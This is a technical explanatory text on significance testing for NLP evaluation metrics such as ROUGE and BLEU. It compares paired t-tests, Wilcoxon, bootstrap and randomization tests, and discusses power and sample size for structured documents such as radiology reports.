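Ignoring the correlation between two systems' results can change whether their difference appears significant. In one of Yeh's comparisons, two methods had precisions of 49% and 64%. A chi-squared test, which assumes independent results, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. A randomization test, which doesn't assume independence, gave a p-value below 0.04.

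For ROUGE, the best evidence comes from the Text Analysis Conference, a yearly evaluation of summarization systems that used unpaired t-tests at the time. Rankel, Conroy and colleagues (2011), in *Ranking Human and Machine Summarization Systems*, reanalysed three years of its scores. They showed that some sets of documents produced much lower scores than others across the systems. They also compared every system with every human summarizer. Human assessors scored the humans significantly higher in every pair, so a good test on ROUGE should detect as many of these differences as possible. On the 464 pairs from 2008, an unpaired t-test on ROUGE-2 detected 375 differences, a paired t-test 409 and the paired Wilcoxon test 402.

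Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among 40 pairs of modern language models from a public leaderboard of right-or-wrong questions. For the median pair, an unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test. A correlation of about 0.53 between the two models' scores would produce this ratio, because the number of questions needed is proportional to the variance of the difference between the scores.

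An unpaired test is the only option when a publication reports average scores but not the per-example scores. *evalci* provides unpaired tests for this case and treats them as conservative, which is correct if the two systems' scores are positively correlated.

### The paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test

A test set of six documents is far too small for a real evaluation, but it lets one check every step by hand:

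| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| System B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.0316, so the standard error is 0.0316/√6, or 0.0129. This makes t 0.03/0.0129, or 2.32. Student's t-distribution for six items gives a p-value of 0.068. An unpaired t-test on the same scores gives a p-value of 0.68.

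These p-values are two-sided, so they count differences at least this large in favour of either system. A one-sided p-value counts only differences in one direction and is about half as large. It is appropriate only if the team chose the direction before seeing the scores.

The paired t-test assumes that the documents are independent and that the average difference is roughly normally distributed. The second assumption becomes safer as the number of documents grows.

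The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. In the example, the only negative difference is the second smallest, so the negative ranks add up to 2 and the positive ones to 19. If the differences are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2⁶, or 64, combinations of signs are equally likely. Six of them give a split at least this lopsided, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

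The Wilcoxon test is robust to extreme values because it uses ranks. Suppose system A had nearly copied the reference for document 4 and scored 0.83 instead of 0.60. The average difference would rise from 0.03 to 0.07, but the p-value of the t-test would also rise, from 0.068 to 0.21, because the extreme value inflates the standard deviation. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.094. Rankel and colleagues cite a theoretical comparison of the two tests for large samples. It shows that the t-test needs about 95 documents to match the power of the Wilcoxon test on 100 if the differences are normally distributed, but that the Wilcoxon test is often much more efficient if they are heavy-tailed.

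The Wilcoxon test ranks the per-document differences by size instead of averaging them, so it can favour the system with the lower average. Suppose system A scores 0.01 higher than system B on 80 documents and 0.06 lower on the other 20. B's average is higher by 0.004, but the Wilcoxon test favours A with a p-value of about 0.01, because A wins on most documents and ranks understate the size of its losses. If a paper ranks systems by their average ROUGE, the paired t-test matches that ranking more closely. The Wilcoxon test comes closer to testing which system usually does better on a single document.

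### Three resampling tests

Both tests need a score for each item, so neither works for a corpus-level metric such as BLEU. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a paper on evaluating code generation, ruled out the Wilcoxon test for this reason and used resampling instead. Three resampling tests are common, and all work for any metric that a program can recompute.

The paired bootstrap extends the bootstrap interval from one system to two:

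1. Draw n items at random from the test set, with replacement.
2. Score both systems on the drawn items and record A's score minus B's.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, for example 10,000.
4. Sort the recorded differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval for the gap, and the gap is significant if the interval excludes zero.

If A scored higher on the full test set, the p-value is twice the share of recorded differences at or below zero. Koehn, who introduced the method to machine translation, instead declared one system better if it won at least 95% of the draws. Since either system can win, this rule produces a false winner about 10% of the time when the systems are equal, 5% in each direction. To match a two-sided test at 0.05, a system has to win at least 97.5% of the draws.

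The paired bootstrap never simulates a world in which the systems are equal. The bootstrap shifted to the null hypothesis does:

1. Draw items and record the differences as in the paired bootstrap.
2. Subtract the mean of all the recorded differences from each one, so that they centre on zero.
3. The p-value is the share of shifted differences that are at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the gap on the full test set.

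The bootstrap usually assumes that the test set represents the population. The shifted version also assumes that if the systems were equal, the differences would have the same spread and shape and only their centre would move. If the bootstrap distribution is symmetric, the two versions give nearly the same p-value, because zero is as far from the centre of the unshifted distribution as the observed gap is from the centre of the shifted one.

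Approximate randomization, also called a permutation test, does not draw new items. It keeps every item and shuffles which system gets credit for which output:

1. For each item, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two systems' outputs.
2. Score the two resulting sets of outputs and record the difference.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 R times, and let c be the number of recorded differences at least as large as the observed gap, ignoring the sign.
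4. The p-value is (c + 1)/(R + 1).

Adding 1 counts the real assignment of outputs as one of the possible shuffles, so the p-value can never be zero. When the number of items, n, is small, a program can go through all 2ⁿ shuffles instead of drawing them at random. Yeh did this for up to 20 responses and used 1,048,576 random shuffles above that.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains the test through the effect of a single swap. When the metric is an average over n items, swapping an item on which the systems differ by d changes the gap by 2d/n. Swapping document 4 in the example reduces the gap from 0.030 to 0.007. For BLEU, the program swaps the stored n-gram counts and lengths for one sentence and recomputes both scores from the totals, so the change in the gap also varies from swap to swap.

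A randomization test assumes that, if the null hypothesis is true, either system could equally well have produced each output. This assumption is enough to keep the Type I error rate at or below the significance threshold for any metric and any number of independent items. The test does not require the items to represent a population, so its conclusion strictly applies only to the items tested. Extending it to new documents requires assuming that the test set represents them.

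The null hypothesis of the randomization test is also stricter than equal averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the test requires differences that are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Two systems can have the same average without meeting this requirement, for example if one does slightly worse on most documents and much better on a few. The requirement matters less with hundreds of items, because the spread of the shuffled averages then depends almost entirely on the size of the differences, which also determines the ordinary standard error.

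The six-document example gives these two-sided p-values:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.068 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.094 |
| Randomization, all 64 shuffles | 0.094 |
| Paired bootstrap, all 46,656 possible draws | 0.018 |
| Shifted bootstrap, all 46,656 possible draws | 0.012 |

Only the two bootstrap tests would show system A to be significantly better. Their p-values are too small for the same reasons that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small test sets; here the bootstrap standard error is 0.0118 instead of 0.0129. The randomization test is too conservative when there are too few possible shuffles. With five documents there are only 32, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and no result can be significant at 0.05.

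### Which test applies to which metric

For BLEU, the options are the bootstrap and randomization. For metrics that average sentence scores, *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) also allows the t-test, giving the translation metric COMET as an example. The t-test is also an option for BERTScore and ROUGE.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) group ROUGE with BLEU as a measure that does not compute a mean, and they count a t-test on such a measure as a mistake. This is right for BLEU but not for the usual ROUGE score, which is an average. Rankel and colleagues checked their p-values for ROUGE against 2,000 random reshufflings of the scores, which generally confirmed them.

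Dror and colleagues suggest running a normality test before choosing a t-test. But a normality test checks the distribution of the individual differences, while the t-test relies on the distribution of their average. With 500 documents, a normality test may well reject normality because of a mild skew that has no practical effect on the p-value, and with 15 it will often miss a skew large enough to matter.

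They also recommend resampling tests over the Wilcoxon test when the distribution is unknown, except on very large data sets, where they consider resampling too slow. Speed is rarely a concern for ROUGE, because a program can resample the stored scores in seconds.

If each system produces several outputs per item, the team has to decide what to pair. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares methods of selecting varied answers from pools of generated ones. Its main test is for whether a gap would hold for other questions, so it uses one difference per question, averaged over the pools. A second test is for whether the gap would recur with new pools and the same questions, so it uses one difference per pool, averaged over the questions. In one comparison with a clustering method, the difference was significant over pools but not over questions. A team that wants to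 know whether a difference between systems would hold on new documents should therefore average over the repeated outputs for each document before testing the per-document differences.

### Koehn's results with the paired bootstrap

Koehn tested the paired bootstrap on the translation systems and the 100 spread-out test sets of 300 sentences that he had used for single scores. His Spanish system scored 2.0 BLEU points higher than his Danish one on the full 30,000 sentences. It also scored higher on 99 of the 100 small test sets, and the difference was statistically significant on 65 of them. The Spanish system's score varied by about four points across these test sets, twice the difference between the systems, but the Danish system's score mostly rose and fell with it.

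Koehn's Portuguese system was only 0.5 points better than the Danish one. The test correctly declared the Portuguese system better on 12 of the 100 test sets, declared the Danish system better on 1, and reached no conclusion on the other 87. Koehn remarked that one wrong conclusion in 20 should be expected at the 95% level. But the 5% applies to comparisons of equal systems, not to the share of declared winners that are wrong, which was 1 in 13 here.

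The detection rate depended on more than the size of the gap. With 300 sentences, the test detected a 2.4-point gap between the German and Finnish systems in 91% of test sets, but a 2.1-point gap between the Portuguese and Greek systems in only 68%. Koehn warned that such rates depend heavily on how similar the systems are.

He also checked whether the percentages were accurate, using 4,140 comparisons on test sets of 100 to 3,000 sentences. When one system won between 90% and 94.9% of the draws, it was truly better 95% of the time. When it won between 50% and 59.9%, it was truly better 52% of the time. These results are reassuring, but the experiment did not measure the Type I error rate, because all nine pairs of systems had a real gap of at least 0.5 points.

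*An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) describes the paired bootstrap as the most commonly used significance test in machine translation. It ran the test with SacreBLEU, a widely used program for computing BLEU, and every difference of more than 0.9 BLEU between two systems in that evaluation was statistically significant.

The BLEU gap needed for significance can vary even between test sets with the same number of sentences. In *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair*, Dhar, Thokchom and Singh (2026) used the same test on 371 sentences in Pnar, a language of northeastern India, and their English translations. Adding a component that learns word order changed the score for translation into Pnar by −1.02 BLEU, with a 95% interval of −2.19 to 0.11 and a p-value of 0.084. For translation into English, the same component gained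 3.72 BLEU, with an interval of 3.16 to 4.30. The interval for translation into Pnar is about twice as wide, although both test sets have 371 sentences.

### The dispute over which test is safer

A year after Koehn's paper, Riezler and Maxwell (2005) argued in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT* that the bootstrap finds significant differences too often. They built six versions of a translation system that differed only in redundant features, and compared the first with each of the other five using NIST, a relative of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams. For every pair, the shifted bootstrap gave a p-value about half as large as approximate randomization did. Because they considered the six versions equally good, they took the bootstrap's lower p-values as evidence that it makes more Type I errors, and they recommended approximate randomization.

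Other researchers often cited this result as proof that the bootstrap is too lenient. Graham, Mathur and Baldwin found a problem in the published procedure in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation* (2014). The procedure took the absolute value of every bootstrap difference, subtracted the mean of these absolute values, and counted the results that were at least as large as the observed gap. Absolute values below the mean became negative and could never count. The procedure therefore measured only one tail of the distribution, while the randomization test measured both.

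A one-sided p-value is roughly half of a two-sided one, so Graham and colleagues suggested doubling the bootstrap values. The last column of the table does this:

| Versions compared | NIST gap | Randomization | Bootstrap as published | Bootstrap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
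| 1 and 5 | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.078 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.026 |

After doubling, the two tests agree to within 0.006, and the bootstrap is more conservative in two of the five comparisons. Graham and colleagues left open whether Riezler and Maxwell ran the procedure as published or only described it incorrectly, but the factor of two in the results suggests that they ran it as published.

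The experiment could not have settled the question in any case, because all five comparisons involve version 1. If that version happened to do unusually well or badly on this test set, all five p-values would be low together. Measuring a Type I error rate requires many separate comparisons between systems known to be equal.

Graham and colleagues then ran corrected versions of the shifted bootstrap and randomization, along with Koehn's paired bootstrap, on systems from a 2012 translation competition. There were 66 pairs of systems for Spanish to English and 55 for English to Spanish, and they used four metrics, including BLEU. At a threshold of 0.05, the three tests gave the same verdicts. At 0.001, they differed on at most two pairs for any metric. (The study also compared the verdicts with human judgments, which is a separate question from whether the tests agree.)

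On this evidence, the choice among the three tests hardly matters for BLEU on a large test set. The competition's test set had about 3,000 sentences, but the bootstrap's weaknesses appear on small test sets.

### Type I error and power on small test sets

Arawjo's simulations for the evalstats package cover small test sets. He tested p-values for comparing two systems as well as intervals, using the same simulated distributions and real benchmark scores for both. He measured Type I error on the real scores by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item, which makes the systems equal. He measured power on simulated scores by shifting one system by 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows his results for continuous scores at a threshold of 0.05. The last column averages over all test set sizes.

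| Scores | Test | Type I error, 20 items | Type I error, 50 items | Type I error, 100 items | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Paired t | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 54.2% |
| Simulated | Wilcoxon | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 53.7% |
| Simulated | Randomization | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 54.1% |
| Simulated | Bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 58.1% |
| Real | Paired t | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.1% | 72.9% |
| Real | Wilcoxon | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 69.6% |
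| Real | Randomization | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 72.4% |
| Real | Bootstrap | 7.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 75.4% |

The bootstrap is moderately too lenient on small test sets. With 20 items, it finds a significant difference between equal systems in 7% of cases instead of 5%, and with 50 or more items the excess is below one percentage point. This leniency partly explains its higher power, since a test that finds more differences also detects more of the real ones.

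In the worst simulated setting, the bootstrap's Type I error rate reached 13.3%, compared with 9.3% for randomization and 9.7% for the paired t and Wilcoxon tests. Each setting had only 300 simulated test sets, so among several hundred settings, a test with a true error rate of 5% would be expected to show a rate near 9% somewhere by chance. Chance could therefore explain the maxima for the other three tests, but the bootstrap's 13.3% is too high for that explanation.

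The simulations favour randomization because swapping real scores at random makes its assumption true. The results therefore cannot show how well it performs when the differences are asymmetric.

Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for continuous scores because it is slightly conservative on small test sets, does not assume a normal distribution and is familiar in many fields. For average ROUGE or BERTScore, the paired t-test and the randomization test are better choices. They control the Type I error about as well, have slightly more power on the real scores, and test the reported average. They are also less likely to contradict the confidence interval reported with them. Arawjo rejected the Wilcoxon test for pass/fail scores partly because it disagreed too often with his recommended interval.

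The evidence is mixed on whether the t-test or randomization has more power. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* reports that a paired Z-test (the paired t-test with a normal distribution instead of Student's t) has more power than randomization, but Arawjo's figures for the t-test and randomization are almost identical. The sign test, which only counts how many documents each system wins, is clearly weaker, with a power of 43.9% on the simulated scores.

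None of these simulations covers corpus-level BLEU. On a test set of fewer than about 100 sentences, randomization is probably the safer choice for the p-value, because it controls the Type I error whatever the number of sentences. Randomization does not produce an interval for the gap, however, so the interval would still have to come from the paired bootstrap, and a paper should mention that it may be too narrow.

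Even on a large test set, two valid tests can give p-values on opposite sides of 0.05. Kotawala compared two models on HellaSwag, a benchmark whose answers are scored right or wrong, and their scores differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The usual large-sample version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, gave a p-value of 0.049. The exact version gave 0.054, and the paired bootstrap interval for the difference included zero. Choosing the test before seeing the scores prevents a team from picking the more convenient p-value.

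## Why a large gap can be noise in structured texts

Many papers report only average scores, so readers have to compare two systems mostly by the size of the gap between their averages. A rule of thumb such as "one ROUGE point is a real improvement" can work for a particular test set, but it fails when the number of documents changes or when the score differences vary more from document to document. Both problems are common with structured texts such as radiology reports and contracts, which follow a fixed template of sections and stock phrases.

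### Is there a gap that implies significance?

Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, looked for such thresholds in the results of public competitions. For summarization, they ran a bootstrap test on every pair of the 58 systems in the 2008 Text Analysis Conference, whose test set had 48 document collections. They plotted the ROUGE gap against the p-value, and most pairs lay near a single curve. Of the 47 pairs with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, 95% had a gap below 1.10 points on a scale of 0 to 100, so a new system that gains 1.10 points on the same test set would probably pass a significance test. The plots for 21 grammatical parsers and 31 translation systems had a similar shape.

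The paper warns against relying too much on the threshold. A smaller gap was often significant when both systems came from the same research group, presumably because their outputs were more alike and their scores more strongly correlated.

Brendan O'Connor, a language-processing researcher, objected in the blog post *p-values, CDF’s, NLP etc* that the curves merely rediscovered a textbook fact. When a score is an average over n independent items, a gap is significant at 0.05 if it exceeds

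1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the two systems. The threshold depends on s and n, so O'Connor thought that nobody needed an experiment to see that a task has no fixed gap that implies significance.

Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick replied in the comments that s differs between pairs of systems. Each point on the plot therefore comes from its own null distribution, and the points need not form a common curve. They did because, near a p-value of 0.05, the size of the test set mattered more than the differences between pairs. Berg-Kirkpatrick also insisted that the paper had found thresholds that loosely imply significance.

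The two positions are compatible. Within one competition, n is fixed and s is similar for most pairs, so a rough threshold exists, but it changes with the test set. The p-values in the paper are one-sided, so p = 0.05 corresponds to a gap of 1.645 standard errors. With 48 collections, a threshold of 1.10 points implies s was about 4.6 points. If s stayed the same, the threshold would be 2.4 points for 10 collections and 0.3 for 500.

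The next table gives the smallest significant gap in a two-sided paired t-test, for scores between 0 and 1.

| Test items | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.143 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.057 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

A gap of 0.05 is far more than enough in some of these cases and far too small in others.

The formula does not apply exactly to BLEU, but Berg-Kirkpatrick noted in the same reply that BLEU scores also approach a bell curve on large test sets. Like ROUGE thresholds, BLEU thresholds do not carry over from one test set to another. In the WMT22 translation evaluation, every difference above 0.9 BLEU was significant, while on the 371 English–Pnar sentences, a difference of 1.02 was not.

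### Few documents

Structured documents are often confidential, and experts have to write or check the references. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (Ganzinger, Kunz and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on data from 25 pancreatic surgery patients. The model needed structured data, so a medical doctoral candidate extracted the details of each hospital stay from free-text records and legible scans of handwritten notes.

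A test set can be small even when documents are plentiful. Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, trained a model on 14,479 physician letters from a German radiation oncology department and tested it on 10 cases. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, had 2,000 reports on a procedure that removes blood clots from the brain, and used 1,900 for training and 100 for testing. In both studies, physicians also assessed outputs by hand, which limits how many cases are practical. But computing ROUGE doesn't require a physician once the references exist, so a team could compute it on a larger test set than the one physicians assess.

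### Scores that jump

A system can lose a whole section of a structured document at once, whereas in ordinary prose it usually loses a few words here and there. Some evaluation programs find each section by its heading and score it separately. If a system writes "Assessment" where the program looks for "Impression", the section scores zero even if the text below the heading is perfect.

ROUGE-L depends on word order, so it can also jump when a program scores the whole document. Suppose a report has two 50-word sections, and a system reproduces both perfectly but in the wrong order. ROUGE-1 is 1, but ROUGE-L is about 0.5, because the longest common subsequence can include only one of the sections.

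Hou and colleagues found a case where one input phrase changed a whole passage. For letters by a particular physician, the model wrote that the patient needed time to decide when the heading was "recommended treatment". When the heading was "planned treatment", it wrote that the patient had agreed, and it described the scheduled procedures. If the model generates the wrong stock passage, the output loses many matching words at once.

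A few omitted sections can produce a large average gap. Suppose systems A and B have equal scores on 37 of 40 reports, and B omits a section in each of the other three, which lowers its ROUGE-L score by 0.45 each time. A leads by 0.034 on average. In a randomization test, only those three reports matter, because swapping equal scores changes nothing. Their scores can be swapped or left in place in eight ways, two of which give a gap at least this large in either direction, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25.

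The size of the jump has no effect on this p-value. If each missing section lowered the score by 0.90, the average gap would double to 0.068, but the p-value would still be 0.25. With five affected reports, the p-value would be 0.0625, and it would fall below 0.05 only with six, all in A's favour. The number of failures is more informative than the average gap when the gap comes entirely from a few failures.

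### Stock phrases

Stock phrases such as "no acute abnormality" raise the scores of every system that has learned the template. Suppose these phrases make up 60% of the words in each reference, and two systems reproduce them all. Any difference in ROUGE-1 recall must then come from the other 40% of the words, so a gap of 0.05 over the whole text is a gap of 0.125 on those words.

Stock phrases in structured reports shrink the average gap and the document-by-document differences by the same factor, so they don't change the result of a paired test. But because they shrink the gap, a threshold for gap size taken from news summaries, which contain fewer stock phrases, could be much too strict for these reports.

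### Sections of one report are not independent

A small test set of 40 reports with 5 sections each gives 200 section-level scores, but these contain less information than 200 independent scores because the scores within a report tend to rise and fall together. If a system gets the main diagnosis wrong, for example, it may miss reference words in the findings, the conclusion and the recommendations.

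Suppose system A leads by 0.05 ROUGE-L on these 200 sections, and the section-level differences have a standard deviation σ of 0.20. Treating the sections as independent gives

standard error = 0.20 / √200 = 0.014

and a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. The p-value is 0.0004, so the lead looks secure.

Now suppose that the differences for two sections of the same report have a correlation ρ of 0.6. For a report with m sections, the variance of the average difference includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

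Var(report average) = (mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²) / m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The last factor is called the design effect. It is the factor by which dependence increases the variance, compared with the same number of independent scores. Here it is

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4

The correct standard error is 0.014 × √3.4, or 0.026. The interval now runs from −0.001 to about 0.10, so it just includes zero, and the p-value rises to 0.055. The 200 sections give the same precision as 200/3.4, or about 59, independent sections.

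The table shows how the result depends on the correlation. The third column gives the Type I error rate of a test that treats the 200 sections as independent. The last column gives the number of reports needed for 80% power, as explained later in this section.

| Correlation within a report | Design effect | Type I error if ignored | Correct 95% interval | Reports for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
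| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.022 to 0.078 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 10% | 0.017 to 0.083 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 19% | 0.009 to 0.091 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 29% | −0.001 to 0.101 | 86 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 38% | −0.012 to 0.112 | 126 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 doubles the rate of false findings.

Scoring more sections per report helps little when the correlation is high. With 40 reports and a correlation of 0.6, an unlimited number of sections would reduce the standard error only from 0.026 to 0.024.

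### Choosing the resampling unit

A team can get a correct interval without estimating the correlation. It can average the section differences within each report and run a paired t-test on the 40 averages. It can also run the paired bootstrap with the report as the resampling unit, which means the program draws whole reports and keeps all their sections for both systems. This bootstrap also works for BLEU if the program adds up the stored n-gram counts for all sentences in the drawn reports. A randomization test must also swap whole reports instead of single sections.

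Most papers compute ROUGE once per document, so sections cause no problem for them. But documents can also depend on each other. One patient may have several reports, and one contract template may underlie dozens of contracts. Hou and colleagues observed that their model had learned the habits of individual physicians, so it may well make similar errors on letters by the same physician. If the team wants to know how the systems would do on new groups, it should resample by the largest group whose members share such influences. A hospital that will treat new patients, for example, should resample by patient.

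Resampling larger units, such as patients instead of reports, leaves fewer independent observations. A test set of 200 reports from 10 patients has only 10 units to resample, and bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few. A t interval on the 10 patient averages is safer.

### Dependence in Koehn's translation data

Dependence between sentences can matter in running text too. In Koehn's block experiment, the Spanish–English system's BLEU scores ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when each test set consisted of every hundredth sentence of the corpus.

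A range four times as wide suggests a variance about 16 times as large. Solving 1 + 299ρ = 16 gives an average correlation ρ of 0.05 between sentences in the same block. This weak correlation has a large effect because each sentence is correlated with 299 others.

The figure of 16 is rough because a range depends on only two extreme scores, and because evenly spread test sets vary less than random ones. Koehn's first two bootstrap intervals for the spread-out sets imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 1.4 BLEU. The variance of the consecutive blocks was 5 to 9 times what those standard errors imply, so an interval computed as if the sentences were independent would have been less than half as wide as it should be.

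These figures are for one system's score. When two systems translate the same block, much of the shared difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted, so the design effect for the gap between them is probably smaller.

### When structure narrows the interval

A fixed template can also make comparisons more precise. If both systems follow it, a long or unusual document tends to lower both scores, so the paired differences vary little.

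Reference length is one reason some documents are harder for every system. In the study by Ganzinger and colleagues, physicians' versions of one discharge summary section averaged 2,047 characters (standard deviation 1,248), while the model's versions averaged 886 (standard deviation 158). A very long reference would lower the recall of any system that writes summaries of about 900 characters, and a paired comparison would remove most of that effect.

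A single score can also be precise on a small set of similar documents. The 25 discharge summaries had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the t interval is 0.23 to 0.27. All the patients had pancreatic surgery at one hospital, so the interval applies only to similar cases.

*LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* has the clearest example of a narrow interval for a gap. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer engineering exercises under the headings Solution, Method and Teaching Points. On 54 test answers, the best version of the smaller model gained 0.076 ROUGE-L over the model before fine-tuning, with an interval of 0.061 to 0.092. That width implies a standard deviation of only about 0.057 in the answer-by-answer differences.

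The template probably contributed to this precision. The untrained smaller model never used the Solution heading and used the Method heading in 13% of its answers. After training, the best version used both every time. A change that affects nearly every answer produces a more stable difference than a section that disappears from three reports in 40.

Whether structure widens or narrows an interval depends on how the systems' scores differ. If both systems score poorly on the same reports, pairing removes the effect of report difficulty. If one system fails on a whole report and the other does not, the score differences for that report's sections all go in the same direction, and the interval widens.

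### How many documents a comparison needs

By convention, researchers often aim for a power of at least 80%. For a paired comparison of averages at a significance threshold of 0.05, the required number of documents is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the per-document differences and δ is the true gap to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 is the value that a standard bell curve stays below 80% of the time.

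In the example with five sections per report, the standard deviation of the report averages is 0.20 × √(3.4/5), or 0.165. To detect a true gap of 0.05, the team needs

n = 2.8² × 0.165² / 0.05² ≈ 86 reports

With 40 reports, the test's power is only about 48%. A team that ignored the correlation would calculate that 26 reports were enough, but the test's actual power would then be 34%. Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of reports needed.

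The formula works only for averages. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), by Dallas Card and colleagues, recommends simulation for other cases. The researcher generates many artificial data sets with a known gap, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

A team with a pilot set of structured documents can adapt this method as follows:

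1. Score both systems on the pilot documents and compute the difference for each document.
2. Subtract the average difference from every value, then add the gap that the test should detect.
3. Draw n documents with replacement and run the planned test on them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The share of significant results in the right direction is the estimated power for n documents.

Drawing whole documents from the pilot preserves the correlation between their sections, but the power estimate still depends on how well the pilot represents the system's output. If a system omits a section in 2% of reports, about two out of three pilots of 20 reports will contain no omission, and the estimated power from those pilots will be too high.

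For BLEU, Card and colleagues modelled how much the gap between two translation systems changes when a program swaps their outputs for one sentence. They fitted the model to four pairs of English–German systems. In their model, a share P₀ of the swaps changes nothing, and a parameter b₀ measures the spread of the rest. The standard error of the gap is then approximately

b₀ × √((1 − P₀) / (2n))

The four pairs had an average P₀ of about 0.13 and b₀ of about 26. With 2,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.38 BLEU, and the power to detect a true gap of 1 BLEU is about 75%, which is the figure Card and colleagues report. The same formula gives a power of about 17% for 300 sentences, and reaching 80% takes about 2,300 sentences.

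These estimates come from a single language pair and treat the sentences as independent. If the sentences came from whole documents and the design effect were 2, the power with 2,000 sentences would fall from 75% to about 46%.

### What low power does to significant results

A test with low power misses most real improvements. Its significant results are also misleading, as Card and colleagues emphasize. Only unusually large observed gaps can pass the test, so published gaps tend to be exaggerated.

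Suppose the true gap in the example with 40 reports is 0.03. An observed gap must exceed 0.051 to be significant, and it does so about 21% of the time. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true gap by at least 70%. A team that publishes only significant results will always overstate the improvement, even if it runs the test correctly.

Significant results can even favour the worse system. In Koehn's experiments with test sets of 100 sentences, the Portuguese system was truly 0.5 BLEU better than the Danish one. The test correctly declared the Portuguese system better on 7% of the test sets and declared the Danish system better on 2%, so about two in nine significant results were wrong.

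Tests on larger test sets can also have low power. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvements that tests on popular language benchmarks could detect with 80% power. For MRPC, which asks whether two sentences have the same meaning and has 1,725 test items, the smallest detectable improvement was about 1.6 percentage points. Among the papers they surveyed, those claiming a new best result improved on their baselines by 0.6 points on average.

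Researchers should calculate power before the experiment, using a gap that would matter in practice. Card and colleagues advise against calculating it from the observed gap. Power calculated that way adds no information beyond the p-value, since a result exactly at the significance threshold always gives a power of about 50%.

### Published comparisons of structured documents

*Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) compared seven report generators on 1,755 chest X-ray reports. It used BLEU and F1 scores, with F1 computed for the diagnoses in the reports and for whether each condition had improved, worsened or stayed the same. The table lists its results alongside those of three smaller studies.

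| Study | Test items | Comparison | Gap | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 10 cases | LLaMA-2 before and after training, ROUGE-L | 0.135 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| Lu and colleagues | 54 answers | Larger model before and after training, ROUGE-L (best version) | 0.087 | 0.069 to 0.104 |
| Lu and colleagues | 54 answers | Larger model before and after training, ROUGE-1 (smallest version) | positive | interval includes zero |
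| Eminovic and colleagues | 83 reports | Highest and lowest of four systems, correct blood-flow grade | 4.8 points | p = 0.89 across all four |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,755 reports | Libra and Maira2, BLEU-4 | 4.5 points | significant |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,755 reports | Maira2 and Libra, diagnosis F1 | 0.6 points | not significant |

Hou and colleagues' result shows that 10 cases can be enough when the gap is very large. They computed ROUGE on short case summaries, while five physicians rated the letters. Training raised the LLaMA-2 model's ROUGE-L from 0.099 to 0.234.

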